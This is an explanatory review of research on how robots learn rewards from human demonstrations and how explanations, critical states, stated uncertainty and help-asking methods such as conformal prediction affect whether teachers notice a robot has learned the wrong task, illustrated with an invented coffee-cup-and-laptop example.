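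*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) calls this problem reward ambiguity and gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for a person walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog alone. They are consistent with a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The intended reward is for stopping for pedestrians or dogs, but a car that learned the reward for pedestrians with dogs might not stop for a stray dog.

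More recordings from the same source may not help. In simulations, Mahmud and colleagues found that accuracy in new environments stopped improving after 128 recordings for simple reward functions and after 1,024 for neural networks.

### A cup of coffee and a laptop

Bobu and colleagues use the example of a robot carrying a coffee mug, where the mug's angle and its distance from the user's possessions may both matter. In an invented version of this example, a user guides a robot's arm as it carries a full cup past a laptop to a table. The laptop stands to one side of the direct route, so the user concentrates on the cup and doesn't think about its distance from the laptop. The user would not want coffee carried over the laptop, but never has to steer around it during the demonstration.

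Suppose the reward is 10 points if the cup reaches the table, plus 10 if it stays upright, minus the length of the route in metres, minus a penalty p if the cup passes over the laptop. The user's wishes correspond to p = 5, but the robot has learned p = 0. The cup stays upright and reaches the table on every route below.

| Position of the laptop | Route | Learned reward (p = 0) | Intended reward (p = 5) |
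|---|---|---|---|
| To one side, as demonstrated | Direct, 1.0 m | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| To one side, as demonstrated | Over the laptop, 1.2 m | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| On the direct route | Over the laptop, 1.0 m | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| On the direct route | Detour, 1.4 m | 18.6 | 18.6 |

With the laptop to one side, the direct route is best under both rewards. This holds whenever 19.0 is at least 18.8 − p, so it is true for any penalty p ≥ −0.2. The software may have set the penalty to zero because that is the simplest choice, or because nobody included the laptop in its list of features.

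The robot now displays the explanation that it has learned to keep the cup upright and take it to the table by a short route. This is faithful because those are the things its reward function counts, and plausible because they are what the user was attending to. But it leaves out the laptop, and nothing in it points to the omission. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment also noticed missing steps less than any other kind of error.

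A sample run can show that the robot has learned the wrong reward only if the learned and intended rewards favour different actions. While the laptop stays to one side, both produce the same movement, so watching the robot repeat the task does not help. When the laptop is on the direct route, the robot carries the cup over the keyboard under the learned reward, but would go around the laptop under the intended one. If the user then demonstrates the detour, that rules out every penalty below 0.4.

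A full list of the robot's weights could also reveal the gap if it showed a weight of zero for the laptop. But if the laptop is not among the robot's features, the list will not include it, and the user will have to notice that it is missing.

### How a teacher differs from someone taking advice

Unlike someone who asks an AI whether a hotel review is fake, a teacher knows what the robot should do. Checking therefore takes little effort once the right case is on the screen. The coffee user needs only a glance at an arm swinging over the laptop to see that something is wrong. Needless doubt also does less harm, because a teacher who doubts a good robot loses the time for another test or demonstration, while a person who rejects correct advice may end up with a wrong answer.

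Teachers have difficulty remembering what their demonstrations left out. The robot's explanation comes from those same demonstrations, so it tends to leave out the same things the teacher overlooked. An explanation that matches what the teacher remembers showing is therefore only weak evidence that the robot has learned the task.

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) models how teachers misjudge what a robot has learned. Teachers cannot observe everything the robot has learned, so they estimate it from the few runs they watch and from their own expectations. Teachers who overestimate the robot stop teaching too early and leave it unable to do the task in some situations, while those who underestimate it waste effort on demonstrations that add almost nothing.

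Whether a teacher spots a robot that has learned the wrong task depends heavily on the kind of check. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 robots have misunderstood their task, and that teachers who read the explanations accept 90% of the robots that learned the right task and 60% of those that didn't.

| Check | Good robots accepted (of 700) | Bad robots accepted (of 300) | Bad robots among those accepted |
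|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | 630 | 180 | 22% |
| Reading it, but accepting half as often | 315 | 90 | 22% |
| A test that 10% of bad robots pass | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |

Being more suspicious of every robot does not help, because the teacher then rejects good and bad robots in the same proportion. The test cuts the share of bad robots among those accepted to under 5%, but only because good robots still pass as often as before. Discriminability (d' in signal detection theory) rises from about 1.0 to 2.6.

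### Which sample runs help a teacher?

Sena and Howard asked 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning to guide a light robot arm through a small maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, which the researchers divided into 140 points. They scored the teaching in two ways:

efficacy = starting points from which the robot succeeds / all starting points

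efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

For example, if a robot succeeds from 105 of the 140 points after five demonstrations, it has an efficacy of 0.75 and its teacher has an efficiency of 0.15. In some conditions, participants saw a picture of the routes the robot would now take from across the zone, with successful routes in green and failures in red. A second experiment had 36 participants. Sena and Howard report that, across the two experiments, evaluation and feedback improved teaching efficiency by roughly 169% to 180% over unguided teaching.

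Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) summarise the two experiments in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* and report that explanations helped only if they conveyed how far the robot's learning generalised. Showing the robot's runs from places the teacher had already taught, or had picked, did not significantly improve teaching. The coffee example suggests a reason, since a user who never thought about the laptop is unlikely to pick a test that involves it.

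The colours also showed teachers whether each run had succeeded. Sena and Howard could colour the runs this way because they had defined success in advance as reaching the goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the maze. A home robot with the wrong reward would judge success by that reward, so it would colour the route over the laptop green.

Gu and colleagues developed a way to choose the runs automatically. They had 26 university staff and students teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. Participants had to lead it to a preferred goal if it could get there in the available moves, and otherwise to a second goal. After each set of five demonstrations, one group saw five sample runs and the other saw none. The runs contained successes and failures in the same proportion as across the whole grid, with the number of failures rounded up. So a robot that failed when it started from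 10% of the squares would fail in one of the five runs, whereas five runs chosen at random would include a failure only 41% of the time.

Both groups then predicted the robot's next move from five squares and its final destination from five others.

| Average number of correct predictions (of 5) | No sample runs | Sample runs |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, early in teaching | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Next move, at the end | 3.3 | 4.0 |
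| Destination, early in teaching | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Destination, at the end | 3.9 | 4.8 |

All four differences were significant, although a processing error removed six people from the destination results. Everyone who saw sample runs taught the robot to reach a goal from every square, while at least four people in the other group did not. One of them gave up after seeing no change in the robot's performance score.

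Participants who saw sample runs were significantly more certain only about their final predictions of the destination, and they did not rate their own understanding higher. Teachers may therefore be unable to tell from their own sense of understanding whether they have taught enough.

The study's results are weaker evidence about misunderstood tasks than they appear, because a run counted as a success if it ended at any goal where a demonstration had ended. A robot that went to the second goal when it could have reached the preferred one would still score 100%. The performance score therefore did not measure the preference between the goals, which is the part of this task most like the laptop.

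Random sampling is also inefficient when a misunderstanding rarely shows. If it affects 5% of situations, five random runs have a 23% chance of including an affected situation, and a 90% chance takes 45 runs. One run would be enough if someone knew which situation to test.

### Can the robot choose the important cases?

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, let the robot's own software choose. They call a situation a critical state if the choice of action matters a great deal there. A car on an empty motorway can safely drift a little or slow down, but when the car in front brakes hard, it must react. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward that the software estimates for taking action a in situation s. A situation is critical if

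highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the designer sets the threshold t. The software then groups similar critical states and displays the most critical one from each group.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 60 online participants with two driving programs. The programs crashed about equally often, but the one with less training failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Participants saw each program in ten critical states, in random situations, or in a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in seven situations where the steering mattered.

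Only people who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse program than from the better one. They were also less inclined to take control from either program than people in the other groups. Seeing critical states therefore increased reliance overall, while helping people tell the programs apart. The analysis combined all seven situations, so it does not show whether people intervened in those where the worse program would have failed.

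An earlier study by the same researchers comes closer to the coffee problem. They showed 72 people sets of critical states from programs that play Pong, a simple video game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. The researchers assembled each set by hand, with at most one error in it. People trusted a program significantly less if it moved the paddle the wrong way. But trust was no lower than for a correct set if the set left out balls arriving from above, which suggested that the program would miss them. Each group had only about 12 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. People who saw incomplete sets or superfluous states tended to take control more often, though this could easily be due to chance.

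The coffee robot's critical states would be incomplete in the same way. Under its learned reward, the route over the laptop scores 19.0 and the detour 18.6, so the gap between the best score and the average is 0.2. Under the intended reward, the gap would be 2.3. Tilting the cup lowers the score by 10 points, so the gap for that decision is 5. With a threshold of 1, the software would show the decision to hold the cup level but not the choice of route, because it selects critical states using the learned reward, which contains the mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that users can spot a missing critical state only if they correctly infer what else the robot treats as critical.

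### Can people read a robot's reward function?

A robot could instead display its reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides explanations of rewards into those that describe features and those that show behaviour. Feature explanations can list every feature and its weight, list only the most important ones, or merge several into a broader concept. Behaviour explanations include sample runs and critical states.

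They also propose four tests of whether a person understands a reward. People can describe how the robot decides, pick out the features it uses, choose the better of several runs, or demonstrate what they think the robot would do. The last test has this score:

1 − (reward of the best run − reward of the person's run) / reward of the best run

The score is calculated with the robot's own reward function, so it can be nearly perfect despite a serious misunderstanding if the robot gives little weight to what the user has misunderstood. Suppose the coffee user believes that the robot will go round the laptop and demonstrates the detour. The score is 1 − (19.0 − 18.6)/19.0, or 0.98, although the user is wrong about the one thing that matters.

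*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) later compared many of these techniques in experiments. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work. Showing the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but showing all or nearly all of it added to the workload. Describing the reward in broader concepts was the next most effective technique, and it reduced the workload when the reward was complex. But broader concepts could also hide a gap in the reward. If a coffee robot summarised its reward as "carry the cup safely", the user would not be able to tell that safety did not include the laptop.

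People without AI expertise can work out a robot's behaviour from a small reward function. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), 15 people read reward functions that gave points for combinations of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. They picked the matching video out of three 91% of the time, compared with 93% when they read a list of facts the robot had to make true. The tasks had only six or seven facts each, and Rani and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for more complex tasks.

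Writing a reward function seems to be harder. Another 15 people watched a robot and tried to write a reward function that would produce its behaviour, and 47% of their attempts were correct. A teacher who notices that a robot has learned the wrong task may still have trouble correcting its reward function by hand.

The participants who read reward functions did not have to judge whether the reward was the one they wanted. The videos also showed them which situations to consider. If a user in the coffee example saw the laptop on the direct route, they could probably work out from the weights that the arm would pass over it. Without a video, they would first have to think of moving the laptop there.

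### Verification tests

Mahmud and colleagues propose a method that does not require the tester to think of the missing situation. The tester picks a familiar situation from the demonstrations and asks the robot to explain its reward there, and the robot displays the reward and how much each feature contributed. For a person walking dogs, the car that learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs would give the dogs themselves little weight. The tester can then see that the car may not stop for a dog alone, although no recording contains one.

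If the tester rejects the explanation, the robot shows one from another reward function that fits the recordings, and the tester picks the better of the two. For simple rewards, each choice halves the remaining candidate reward functions on average if the pairs are random. Removing 90% of the candidates then takes about 3.3 choices (log₂ 10), and removing 99% takes about 6.6 (log₂ 100). Mahmud and colleagues note that real pairs may not be random.

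The explanation must show the direction of each feature's influence as well as its strength. In a simulated version of the dog example, the average penalty was 4.2 without feedback on explanations. Feedback on explanations that showed both reduced it to 2.0, the lowest possible. Explanations that showed only strength revealed that dogs mattered, but not whether the car should stop for them, and the penalty rose to 15.6.

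Mahmud and colleagues ran these tests on computers and report no human testers. They assume that the tester's feedback is accurate, so their results show how much accurate feedback can improve a reward, not how often people would give it. The method can reveal a neglected feature only if that feature is on the robot's list of features, so the method would help if the robot gave a laptop zero weight but not if the laptop were missing from the list.

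### Comparing what the robot learned with what the teacher meant

Another approach is to ask teachers what they want to teach and compare their answers with what the robot has learned. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tested this with 150 online participants, who taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle. In each of up to 25 rounds, a participant placed three tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. The robot learned whatever the tokens had in common, or that they all differed in some respect. Participants also wrote down, in at most ten words, what they wanted to teach.

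The participants were in three groups of 50. One received no feedback on each round, and one learned only whether the robot had picked up anything. For the third, a language model extracted the intended concepts from the participant's note, and the feedback depended on a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that match the intention / all learned concepts)

The two kinds of feedback differ when a participant wants to teach "large" but places three small tokens, so the robot learns "small". Feedback on performance alone is positive because the robot has learned something, and the participant may conclude that it has learned "large". Feedback based on the mismatch score is negative because the score is 1.

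Participants given feedback on their intentions taught an average of 10.5 of the 13 concepts, compared with 9.5 for those given performance feedback and 8.9 for those given none. The difference between the two feedback groups was barely significant in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The group given feedback on intentions did not report a better understanding of how the robot learned, and rated the feedback slightly less helpful (1.9 against 2.3 on a five-point scale). Richter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that feedback on intentions improved understanding.

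The formula counts only the concepts that the robot learned, so the score does not rise when the robot misses one that the teacher wanted. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to convey different shapes and colours, and the robot learns only the colours. The formula gives 0, a perfect match, but the paper reports 0.5, which would be right if the score were divided by the number of intended concepts.

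Neither version would help the coffee user, because the comparison includes only what the teacher thinks to write down. The user would write that the cup should stay upright and reach the table. The robot has learned both, so the mismatch would be zero.

### Did anyone see a false explanation?

An explanation can be true but incomplete, as in the coffee example, or it can misdescribe what the robot has learned. These studies provide almost no evidence about the second case.

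| Study | People who took part | What the explanation showed | Was it ever false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sena and Howard | 30 and 36 | Routes computed from what the robot had learned | No |
| Gu and colleagues | 26 | Sample runs, including failures | No |
| Huang and colleagues, driving | 60 | Critical states of real programs | No |
| Huang and colleagues, Pong | 72 | Critical states of imaginary programs | No, since there was no real program to misdescribe |
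| *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations* | Not given in its summary | Reward information in several forms | None reported |
| Rani and colleagues | 15 readers | Correct rewards and goals | No |
| Mahmud and colleagues | None reported | Contributions of features to the reward | No |
| Richter and colleagues | 150 | Whether the robot had learned something | No, but sometimes misleading |
| Narayan | 39 | Wrong sample runs, for 12 people | Yes, but labelled as wrong |

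Narayan's participants were learning how a robot behaves, not teaching it. They watched correct runs and then answered practice questions. One group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. The groups did not differ significantly on a test immediately afterwards or on a second test about a day later, which 30 people took. Narayan's abstract suggests that wrong examples and self-explanation improved retention, but the change from the first test to the second also did not differ significantly between groups. Because participants knew that the routes were wrong, the study could not show whether they would have noticed the mistakes by themselves.

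A false explanation could do more harm than an incomplete one to the user teaching the robot to carry coffee. Suppose a language model writes the robot's explanation without access to its reward function. It might write that the robot keeps the cup upright and away from electronics, because a sensible person would do that. The robot would still have no penalty for passing over the laptop, but the user would now have a reason not to test it. A run with the laptop on the direct route would expose the mistake, because the learned reward controls the arm, not the explanation. None of these studies measured how many teachers would still ask for that run after reading a reassuring explanation.

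## Does it help if a robot says what it is unsure about?

A robot that reports where its learning is weak could prompt its teacher to test it with the laptop in the way. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) argues for such reports. For instance, if a car learning to drive reports that it is least certain about merging, its teacher can give it more examples of merging. The review adds that such reports may increase the teacher's trust in the robot. More trust is risky, however, if the robot reports the wrong gap or fails to report one.

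### How a robot can look for gaps in what it was taught

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a method for the coffee-cup problem. They assume that people can't attend to everything while guiding a robot's arm, so their demonstrations convey some features well and others badly. In their model, the probability that a person gives demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

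Here φᵢ(τ) measures feature i over the whole movement, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it while demonstrating. Older models use a single β for all features, which assumes that people attend to everything equally.

In this formula, θ and β only appear multiplied together, so someone who doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0) gives the same kind of demonstrations as someone who cares but isn't thinking about it (β = 0). The robot can't tell them apart from the demonstrations, so it has to work out what to ask about and then ask.

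Merker and colleagues use variation as the clue. People who attend to a feature tend to handle it the same way each time. Suppose a user gives five demonstrations in which the cup passes the laptop at distances of 10, 35, 60, 22 and 48 cm and tilts by 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 degrees. The variances are

laptop: (25² + 0² + 25² + 13² + 13²)/4 = 397 cm²

tilt: (0.4² + 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.4²)/4 = 0.3 degrees²

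These numbers alone don't show that the user neglected the laptop, because they are in different units. In metres, the same distances have a variance of 0.0397, which is smaller than the variance of the tilt. Some features also naturally vary more than others. The distance to a laptop changes with the start and end of the route even when the teacher is careful, while a full cup has only one good angle.

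The robot therefore compares each variance with simulated variances of the same feature. Merker and colleagues simulated people who attended to every possible combination of features, repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each simulated person, and recorded each feature's variance. This produced two reference distributions per feature, one for people who attend to it and one for people who don't.

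Suppose the references show that a laptop variance of 397 has a likelihood of 0.08 if the user attended to the laptop and 0.40 if not. For a tilt variance of 0.3, the likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.05. If all combinations were equally probable beforehand, the robot would calculate:

| Features the user neglected | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.040 | 15% |
| Laptop only | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200 | 76% |
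| Tilt only | 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 | 2% |
| Both | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 | 8% |

The robot picks the most probable combination and tells the user that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. A language model therefore first removes features it classifies as irrelevant to the task, so the robot also doesn't ask the user about apples and forks.

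The user then gives new demonstrations that focus on the laptop. The robot assigns the laptop a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and does the opposite for the other features. So it learns about the laptop mainly from the new demonstrations and about the cup mainly from the old ones. In simulations, the robot recovered the intended reward with fewer extra demonstrations this way than when it asked about features at random.

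### What happened when the robot named the gap?

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug. Each person worked under three conditions. In the first, the robot requested demonstrations without giving guidance. In the second, it performed the movement it had learned and then requested demonstrations. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations to a robot that had learned too little about the distance to people, and three to one that had learned too little about the distance to the laptop.

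The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved. On their scale, 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test movements.

| What participants received | How the robot learned from the demonstrations | Mean change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Unweighted | −0.018 |
| A run by the robot | Unweighted | −0.016 |
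| The name of the feature | Weighted | +0.021 |
| The name of the feature | Unweighted | −0.017 |

In the main comparison (the first three rows), naming the feature did significantly better than the other two conditions. But without the weighting (the last row), the same demonstrations were no more useful than the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, though naming the feature still did slightly better.

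The weighting therefore accounts for most of the measured gain. Merker and colleagues argue that weighting is justified only after the robot has named a feature, because otherwise nobody knows what the person was attending to. Their argument is reasonable, but it means the benefit came mostly from telling the learning software what the new demonstrations were about. The study had 12 participants, so it may have missed a moderate improvement in the demonstrations themselves.

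The explanation did change what people attended to. Participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified what it had failed to learn. They made these mistakes even though the researchers had told them all four goals of the task, including staying away from electronics, and repeated the goals before each condition. A teacher who has forgotten about the laptop would probably have more trouble diagnosing the problem by watching the robot.

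But when a robot only names a feature, people still have to guess what to do about it. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to it than in the other conditions. Others kept the mug as far away as possible. On average, the distance hardly changed. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

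The experiment can't show what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong, which is its biggest limitation for judging explanations. The researchers had the robot always name the right feature so that they could separate the value of a correct explanation from the accuracy of the detection method.

The weighting could make a wrong diagnosis worse. Suppose the robot should have named the laptop but names the distance to people instead. It then assumes that the user was careful about the laptop in the first demonstrations, so it takes the widely varying distances from the laptop as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. If the user keeps the robot far from the laptop in the new demonstrations, the robot largely ignores this because it assumes that the user was thinking about people.

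### Asking people to choose between two movements

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices. The robot shows the user two movements that differ mainly in the feature it is uncertain about, and the user picks the better one. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, starts over on poorly demonstrated ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have a weight near zero.

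Another 12 people answered ten such questions per task, with or without a message naming the feature. Both the targeted questions and the message significantly improved the learned reward. Participants also found questions easier to answer with the message. But when there is a message, the robot's software interprets answers as if the person considered only the named feature, so the improvement in the learned reward again doesn't come from the words alone. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

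This study also used the true diagnosis, but the simulations give some idea of what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. When the robot wrongly flagged a feature that the demonstrations had conveyed well, it discarded good information and performed worse until the simulated user's answers had replaced it. Continued answers correct this kind of error but may not correct a missed feature, because the robot remains confident about that feature and asks few questions that would reveal the mistake. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the diagnosis carry over into what the robot learns.

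### When the robot reports no uncertainty

The detection method flags only features that vary more than expected, so it can miss a feature that never varied. If the laptop always stood to one side of the user's route, the distances might be 40, 41, 40, 39 and 40 cm, with a variance of 0.5. The user would seem to have kept the cup 40 cm from the laptop on purpose, even though they never thought about the distance. Merker and colleagues mention in their introduction that a feature may stay constant during teaching, but their method has no test for this.

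A robot could check whether the demonstrations covered the distances it might encounter later. If they covered only 39 to 41 cm, it could report that it had never seen the laptop at any other distance. That report would prompt the user to run the test they need, with the laptop outside that range.

Alternatively, the laptop may be missing from the robot's list of features, which leaves the robot with no distances to calculate a variance from. Merker and colleagues assume that a suitable list exists, and note that designers can write one or have a language model generate it. Neither kind of list will cover everything in a particular home.

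The language model that filters the list can also remove a feature that matters. It is instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect clearly bad results from ignoring it, and to discard it if this is unclear. This reduces pointless questions, but the model discards doubtful features without asking the user. For example, it might keep the laptop but discard a handwritten letter that the user would hate to see stained. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could first name the features it is unsure about and ask whether they matter. This would help with the letter only if the robot asked before filtering.

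In all these cases, the robot could carry coffee over the laptop or the letter without reporting any uncertainty about it. The user might take its silence as a sign that it had learned the task. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 robots have misunderstood their task, and half of these misunderstandings show up in the variation. The method catches 90% of those (135 robots) and falsely flags 10% of the 700 robots that understood the task (70 robots). Of the 795 robots that report no uncertainty, 165 (21%) have still misunderstood the task, compared with 30% of all the robots.

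A message about another feature could be equally misleading. If the robot says it is unsure about the distance to people, a user may reasonably assume it has no problem with the laptop.

### Robots that ask before acting

Other robots report uncertainty about a single request, such as which of two bowls to put in the microwave. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that asks the user when several actions remain likely, and comes with a statistical guarantee. It works as follows:

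1. A language model suggests four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model assigns a confidence to each option.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the user chooses one or stops the robot.

The threshold comes from a technique called conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right action in each. They scored each example as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action, so a high score means low confidence in that action. To succeed in 85% of new scenarios, the basic method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st (0.85 × 401, rounded up). If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.28.

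If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It has a 341/401, or 85%, chance of falling within the first 341, and in those cases the robot keeps the right action. Because an unlucky set of examples could produce a poor threshold, Ren and colleagues adjusted it so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets they might have collected.

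The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A worse model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often. When planning for a kitchen robot, an older OpenAI model still met the 85% target but needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the Google model that the researchers mainly used.

Here are three invented cases in which the user wants the plastic bowl in the microwave and the threshold is 0.28:

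| Confidence in plastic bowl | Confidence in metal bowl | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | Both | The robot asks |
| 0.86 | 0.08 | Plastic | The robot acts correctly |
| 0.12 | 0.80 | Metal | The robot heats the metal bowl without asking |

The last case is compatible with the guarantee, which allows the robot to be wrong in 15% of scenarios. The user cannot tell this case from the second one, because the robot asks no question in either.

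In experiments with a real kitchen robot, KnowNo, which can ask for help, chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% for a version that never asked. It completed the task 76% of the time, compared with 51%. Asking for help improved both rates, but the robot needed help in two thirds of trials, and even a correct plan did not always lead to a completed task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

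The 85% guarantee is an average over all scenarios. A robot could meet it by handling common requests perfectly and failing every time on a rare kind that makes up 15% of the total. For a user who often makes that kind of request, the robot would succeed far less than 85% of the time.

The calculation also depends on new scenarios coming from the same source as the examples. Someone else's kitchen may contain different objects, and its owner may word requests differently. According to *When Environments Shift* (2026), the standard guarantee may then fail. The paper describes a version that holds for shifts up to a fixed size, but the designer must still decide how large a shift to allow for. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of when robots should request help, also notes that the guarantee formally holds only if the robot's training, calibration and test data all come from the same source.

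Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model describes the surroundings correctly. If the text omits the laptop, the model may be so confident in the direct route that the robot does not ask for help. Collecting examples could reveal this weakness only if some of them had the laptop in the way and the people labelling them noticed it.

The guarantee assumes that users answer correctly, which is the assumption most relevant to overreliance. The robot offers a short list of actions that a language model rates as plausible, and the user must pick the right one or stop the robot if none is right. Ren and colleagues did not test how often people manage this. If the robot asked for help in 67% of scenarios and users chose wrongly one time in ten, the success rate could fall from 85% to as low as about 78%.

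Later systems address other limitations:

- *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the language model write an explanation before the calibration step, to detect ambiguous requests better.
- *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) also limits how often the robot asks for help.
- *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) has a robot try to resolve its uncertainty with its teammates before it turns to a person.

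Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their system predicts the results of several possible movements and describes them in words. A model that reads text and images then picks the movements that fit the request, and can also pick "none of the above". The robot acts if the model picks one movement, asks the user if it picks several, and requests further training if it picks only "none of the above".

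Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model. Unlike KnowNo, their system can recognise that a robot lacks a skill. But if a movement would carry a cup over a laptop and its description doesn't mention this, the model has no basis for rejecting the movement.

### What if the stated uncertainty is wrong?

None of the robot studies from 2025 and 2026 described here tested people with a false statement of uncertainty. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came close. The researchers recruited 112 people online to judge whether they would want a robot to do household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. Some of the information was presented as the robot's estimate of its own success rate, but the numbers were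 accurate because they came from real test results.

People reported more trust and confidence in the robot when the success rate was higher. They would probably respond the same way to a rate that was too high, since they could not check it. An honest rate can also mislead if it comes from few trials. One of the study's sample messages gave the robot's success rate on a similar task as 80%, or four of five attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

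The nearest evidence on false confidence comes from a study that did not involve a robot. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people AI advice on logic puzzles. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved accuracy by 20%, but miscalibrated scores improved it by only 2%, which could be due to chance. People were more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI's confidence score was high, and to reject right advice when a miscalibrated AI's score was low. They also rated the system as more useful when its confidence was high.

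Warning people that an AI's confidence scores are unreliable may not help them make better decisions. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), such warnings helped participants understand the miscalibration but also led them to reject more correct advice, and their decisions did not improve.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes from earlier research that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. For the coffee robot, this could make matters worse, because every delivery succeeds and reassures the user as long as the laptop stays to one side.
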